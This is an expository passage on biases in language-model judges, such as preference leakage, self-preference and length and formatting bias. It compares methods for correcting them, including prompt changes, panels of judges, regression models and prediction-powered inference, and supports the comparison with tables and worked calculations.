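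A model can also inherit the preferences of the judge that later evaluates it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li et al. (2026) found that judges favoured models trained on text written by a language model related to the judge. The judge and the writer could be the same model, one could be derived from the other, or they could belong to the same family. The bias appeared with several models and on several benchmarks, and Li et al. report that it is harder to detect than previously known biases.

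Suppose two teams start from the same open model. One trains it on answers written by GPT-4o and the other on answers written by Gemini, and GPT-4o then judges the two resulting models. The first team's model may win because it has learned GPT-4o's habits, even though GPT-4o wrote none of the answers being judged. An evaluator who checked only whether the judge was also a competitor would miss this bias. To detect it, the evaluator would need the developers to disclose where their training data came from.

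*The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that adding Chatbot Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate, and warned that developers with more access to such data had an advantage. Arena replied that the experiment used Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, an AI judge and no human labels, and is not representative of the votes on its site. The training could have made the model more useful for the kinds of questions Arena users ask, or it could have taught the model a style that the judge rewards. Only human votes on the same answers could show whether people also saw the improvement.

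## Trials of corrections for judge bias

Evaluators can try to correct a judge's bias by changing the prompt or procedure, adding more judges, or adjusting the verdicts afterwards. The first is usually the easiest because it needs neither human labels nor statistics.

### Changing the prompt or the procedure

*Judging the Judges*, the 2026 study of bias corrections, compared several such changes on 400 MT-bench items and 200 LLMBar pairs. Each judge first worked from a minimal prompt. The researcher then tried four changes:

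- **Both orders.** The judge sees each pair twice with the answers swapped, and a changed choice counts as a tie.
- **Rubric.** The judge gives scores from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and then a separate verdict.
- **Reasoning first.** The judge writes a step-by-step analysis before its verdict.
- **Combined.** The judge uses the rubric and reasons step by step in one prompt, and does so in both orders.

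The table shows each judge's agreement with the human labels in per cent, first on MT-bench and then on LLMBar.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0, 83.5 | 66.7, 76.0 | 66.0, 84.0 | 66.2, 83.5 | 65.5, 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0, 74.0 | 58.8, 70.0 | 60.0, 74.0 | 65.2, 87.0 | 69.5, 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0, 73.4 | 66.5, 62.3 | 64.0, 71.9 | 65.4, 76.4 | 65.7, 65.3 |
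| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0, 66.5 | 68.0, 60.0 | 67.2, 58.5 | 66.0, 70.5 | 69.5, 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5, 80.0 | 68.2, 78.5 | 65.5, 82.0 | 65.5, 83.0 | 71.0, 81.0 |

Reasoning first never lowered agreement on either benchmark, and it raised Claude's by 13 points on LLMBar. The combined method gave three judges their highest agreement on MT-bench but lowered Llama's by 13 points on LLMBar. Of the 20 changes in agreement on MT-bench, three remained significant after correction for multiple tests: Claude's gains from reasoning first and from the combined method, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain from the combined method.

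Judging in both orders lowered agreement on LLMBar for all five judges, but much of that loss comes from the scoring. Every LLMBar pair has a labeled winner, so a tie always counts as an error, and the method is right only when the judge is right in both orders. If GPT-4o is equally accurate in either order and never calls a tie itself, the published figures imply that it was right in both orders on 62.3% of pairs, right in only one on 22.2% and wrong in both on 15.5%. It would then be right on 80% of the pairs where its two verdicts agreed, compared with 73.4% for a single order. Counting a tie as half right would bring its score back to 73.4%.

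On MT-bench, extra ties have the opposite effect on the score, because some of them match items that people also labelled ties. A higher agreement rate there doesn't prove that the judge compares answers better.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders does not correct length bias. Xu and colleagues tested this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* on sets of 30 answers in which length was unrelated to quality. Taking the majority over both orders found 61% of the five best answers, the same as ordinary win counting.

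Reasoning first weakened the preference for markdown. Claude's style score fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. If there were no ties, the lower scores would mean that they still picked the markdown version about 75% and 80% of the time. No strategy in the study reduced verbosity bias in every judge.

Telling a judge to ignore a feature is a weak safeguard. In the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT still strongly favoured the second answer, although the prompt told it not to let order affect its judgment. *Judging the Judges* recommends either removing formatting before judging or telling judges to disregard it, but none of the strategies in the table does either. Removing formatting is more reliable, though it also removes any help the formatting gives a reader.

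### A separate choice for each criterion

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by having the judge choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins most of the five choices wins the comparison. The idea is that a familiar style may make an answer seem better overall, but is less likely to affect the judge's choice on a narrow question such as which answer is more accurate.

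They tested this on the four judges that most strongly preferred their own answers, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Much of that drop comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from about 31 points to 9. For the other three judges, the published figures imply an average fall of only 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers averaged. Those judges would still favour their own answers by 15 to 17 points.

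The trial left out the judges that disfavour their own answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is also unclear which change produced the gain, because the paper describes the original procedure both as a single choice between two answers and as separate scores from 0 to 10. Asking the judges to reason before choosing sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

The rubric in *Judging the Judges* also had five criteria but made little difference for most judges. In that study, the judge gave its verdict separately and could disregard its own scores, whereas Yang and colleagues' method calculates the verdict from the five choices. *Judging the Judges* also measured agreement with people, while Yang and colleagues measured self-preference.

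### Panels of judges

If one judge favours long answers and another favours short ones, combining their verdicts should cancel part of each bias. Combining verdicts can't cancel a bias that the judges share, and a majority vote can make it stronger.

The markdown scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B illustrate this. Without ties, the scores mean that the three judges pick the markdown version of an equally good answer 88%, 84% and 70% of the time. If they choose independently, at least two of them pick markdown in

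0.88 × 0.84 × 0.70 + 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.30 + 0.88 × 0.16 × 0.70 + 0.12 × 0.84 × 0.70 ≈ 0.91

or 91% of comparisons. The panel is more biased than any of its members.

Errors that judges share also limit what a panel adds to a single judge. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models from ten developers label 1,000 items in each of three language tasks. In two tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people also labeled each item.

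One of their measures treats the most common human label as correct and asks how many independent judges the panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, r is 0 and 32 judges are worth 32 independent votes. The panel of 32 was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, which implies an r of about 0.43 to 0.49. At an r of 0.49, five judges are worth 1.7 votes, and a panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.49, or about 2.

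Another measure compares the panel's split with the split among people. Suppose 60% of people choose one of two labels and 40% choose the other. One random person's label has an average squared error of 0.48 against that split, and the split among m random people has an average error of 0.48/m. If all 32 judges choose the first label, their error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so on that item the panel is as accurate as 0.48/0.32 = 1.5 people. If the judges split 80% to 20%, their error is 0.08 and they are as accurate as 6 people.

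| Measure of the 32-judge panel | Sentence task 1 (MNLI) | Sentence task 2 (SNLI) | Explanations (αNLI) | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes with independent errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| People, by closeness to the human split | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| People, by variety of errors | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The toxic comments were a separate check with a partly different panel. The last row is higher because it measures how many different ways the judges err, and a panel can err in many ways while its average stays far from the split among human raters. Li and colleagues estimate that, by the second measure, 32 judges reached 94% to 96% of what a panel of unlimited size could achieve on the three main tasks.

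Changing a panel's members helped more than adding judges. In panels of five or seven judges, the researchers replaced up to two of the most accurate with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the measure of variety rose by 25% to 56%. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items. All four tasks ask for a label, and judges that compare long answers may share more or fewer errors.

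### Estimating what judges share

Instead of counting votes equally, an evaluator can model why judges agree. In Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, each judge's score depends on the quality of the answer and on confounders, which are other features that influence several judges at once. In simplified form,

score from judge j = aⱼ × quality + bⱼ × confounder + the judge's own error

The method uses the judges' scores and no human labels. It separates links between particular judges from patterns shared by the whole panel. It then splits the shared patterns into factors, selects one factor as quality, and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. If three of five judges favour long answers, their scores will correlate more than quality alone explains, and the method can treat the excess correlation as a confounder.

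To identify which factor is quality, Zhao and colleagues normally choose the pattern that accounts for the most shared variation. They assume that quality affects all judges, while confounders are weaker or affect only some. If all five judges favour length to the same degree, quality and length produce the same pattern and the method can't tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where the assumption may fail. They report that the method reduced errors on 12 public benchmarks by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. With the largest reduction, an error rate of 30% would fall to about 22%.

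Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, adjust each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. They start from the Elo update:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In Elo ratings, K limits how many points one comparison can add or subtract. With K at 32, a system that beats an equally rated rival gains 32 × (1 − 0.5), or 16 points. In UDA, a small neural network sets K for each comparison and can score the result somewhere between a win and a loss. With a K of 20 and the win scored as 0.7, the system would gain only 4 points. The network's inputs include how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can discount wins that may come from self-preference. The researchers trained it to bring every judge's ratings close to the average across judges.

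Ten models judged one another's answers. On 100 new prompts with human labels, the typical spread between judges' ratings of the same system fell from about 194 Elo points to 71 after correction. Training aimed to reduce this spread, so the average correlation with human rankings, which rose from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence. Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

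Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may make a very accurate judge slightly worse by pulling it towards the others. They also warn that the method may reinforce a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Regression models of bias

A regression can estimate a judge's biases and the quality of the systems together. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes Bayesian generalised linear models for this. For pairwise verdicts, a model of that type might take the form

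log-odds that grader g prefers answer a to answer b = θa − θb + βg × (length of a − length of b) + γg × (a is from g's family − b is from g's family)

The θ terms measure quality and are the same for all graders, human or AI. βg measures how much grader g favours long answers, and γg measures how much it favours answers from its own model family. Each bracket in the last term is 1, 0 or −1. "Bayesian" means that the evaluator starts with a range of plausible values for every term, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it. This gives an estimate for each system and each bias, with its uncertainty.

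The evaluator can then set a judge's β to zero and calculate, without running the judge again, how often it would agree with people if it had no length bias. The framework also handles absolute scores. The demonstrations use simulated examples, so the framework's accuracy on real verdicts is still untested.

Any such regression needs information that separates bias from quality. Xu and colleagues proved that a judge's comparisons alone don't contain it when every answer has its own quality and a fixed length. Suppose answers A and B are short, C is long, and the judge prefers C to B in 73% of comparisons, B to A in 73%, and C to A in 88%. These three explanations fit the verdicts equally well:

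| Explanation | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Bonus for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is unbiased | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The judge has a moderate bias | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The judge has a strong bias | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In every row, the log-odds that C beats B are 1, which is a probability of 73%. But C is the best answer in the first row, ties with B in the second, and ties for last in the third.

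A regression still returns a single answer, because its prior determines which one. The usual prior assumes that quality is unrelated to length. Here that gives a bonus of about 1.5, which makes C exactly as good as the average short answer and puts B first. If C really was better, the correction makes the ranking worse. The validity of the length-controlled AlpacaEval score likewise depends on how much of the effect of length is bias.

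In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the correction helped when quality and length were nearly unrelated, but did harm once their correlation passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. On SummEval's news summaries, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries identified from 52% to 43%.

Adding human grades of the same answers to the regression makes it possible to estimate how much more the judge favours length than people do. The regression still can't determine each preference separately, because a length bonus of 1.5 from the judge and 0.5 from people would fit the data as well as 1 from the judge and 0 from people.

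### Two designs that separate length from quality

If the evaluator can rewrite the answers, the simplest solution is to write a short and a long version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality by design, so any preference between them measures the bias. In the example, if the long version of A beats the short one half the time, the judge has no length bias. If it wins 73% of the time, the bonus is 1.

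Xu and colleagues built 24 such sets from 15 contents each and had four open models judge them. They then varied the number of contents. With only eight, the verdicts were about 50,000 times as probable under the best-fitting length bonus as under the worst-fitting bonus within a point of it. When they ignored the pairing of versions, every bonus fitted the same verdicts equally well. The design works only if the longer version adds nothing useful, and a judge may react differently to length in naturally written answers.

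The other design uses a few comparisons that have trusted labels from people or a stronger judge. The evaluator ranks the answers with and without the length correction and keeps the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. This tests whether the correction helps, without estimating the bias.

In 6,000 trials with five trusted labels, the rule wrongly turned the correction on twice when length was a real sign of quality. With ten or more labels, it never did. Because the trials reused 60 sets of answers, Xu and colleagues estimate that the failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule also often left the correction off when it would have helped, turning it on only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with 40. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about 14 cents per set, ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole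 evaluation.

### Length bias in fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues ran fifteen judges on their sets of 30 answers, about half of them padded with clauses that added no content. The padding was unrelated to quality by design, so the usual assumption held and the correction was appropriate. The second column of the table converts the published length term into how often the judge would pick a padded answer over an equally good unpadded one. The last two columns show how many of the five best answers the judge's ranking found.

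| Judge | Picks the padded answer | Sets tested | Best answers found, uncorrected | Best answers found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 10 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 81% | 10 | 64% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 5 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53% | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
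| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 3 | 93% | 87% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. The evidence of bias in the cheap judges is good, although the gains from correcting it are statistically significant on their own only for Llama and Qwen. A simpler correction, which subtracts the part of each answer's score that correlates with length, worked as well as the full model.

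The claim about frontier judges is too strong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still leaned towards padded answers, though not enough to rank them above clearly better ones. Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on one set each, and they caution that a perfect score there means only that they found no bias in a small sample. In *Judging the Judges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro often preferred the longer of two answers with the same content. A frontier judge may therefore rank clearly different answers correctly and still prefer the longer one when two answers are close in quality.

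GPT-4o mini always preferred an answer with added elaboration to an equally good plain one, but it marked down answers padded with obvious filler. The correction can hurt a judge that doesn't need it, as it did with Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred brief answers.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

If the evaluator only needs a system's win rate, there is no need to work out which bias distorts it. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula:

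corrected win rate = (1/N) × Σ verdict + (1/n) × Σ (human label − verdict)

A verdict or label is 1 if the system wins and 0 if it loses. The first sum covers N comparisons that only the judge has assessed. The second covers n randomly chosen comparisons that both the judge and a person have assessed.

Take judge B, which picked the longer answer in every close pair and gave the wordy system X a win rate of 65% when people split evenly. Suppose the evaluator collects 10,000 verdicts and 400 further comparisons with human labels. In 67 of the 400, the judge chooses X and the person chooses Y. In 7, it is the other way round. The correction is

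(7 − 67) / 400 = −0.15

and the corrected win rate is 65% − 15 points, or 50%.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 400 labels. The differences between label and verdict have a variance of 0.1625, so the standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 10,000 + 0.1625 / 400) ≈ 0.021

Combining the judge's verdicts with the 400 human labels gives a 95% margin of about 4.1 points either way, compared with 4.9 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 580 human labels to get the same margin. A refinement that gives the verdicts less weight comes closer to the maximum saving that Dorner and colleagues calculated.

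### When the human labels share the bias

The method corrects the judge to match the human labels, including any bias in them. Suppose careful experts would split evenly between X and Y, but the people who supply the labels choose the longer answer in 60% of close pairs. Their labels would give X a win rate of 53%, so the corrected estimate would be about 53% instead of 50%. More labels would only narrow the margin of error around 53%.

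The test with trusted labels has the same weakness. On Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each question, Xu and colleagues found that the method identified 58% of the top two answers without a length correction and 52% with one. They note that GPT-4 rewards detail. The correction may have removed credit for real quality, or it may have removed a bias that GPT-4's ranking shares, and the rankings can't show which.

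It can also help to have people compare the same content at two lengths without knowing what changed. If they prefer the longer version, the evaluator learns how much the labels favour length. The evaluator then has to decide whether that preference should count, for example by checking whether readers understood the longer version better or only liked it more.
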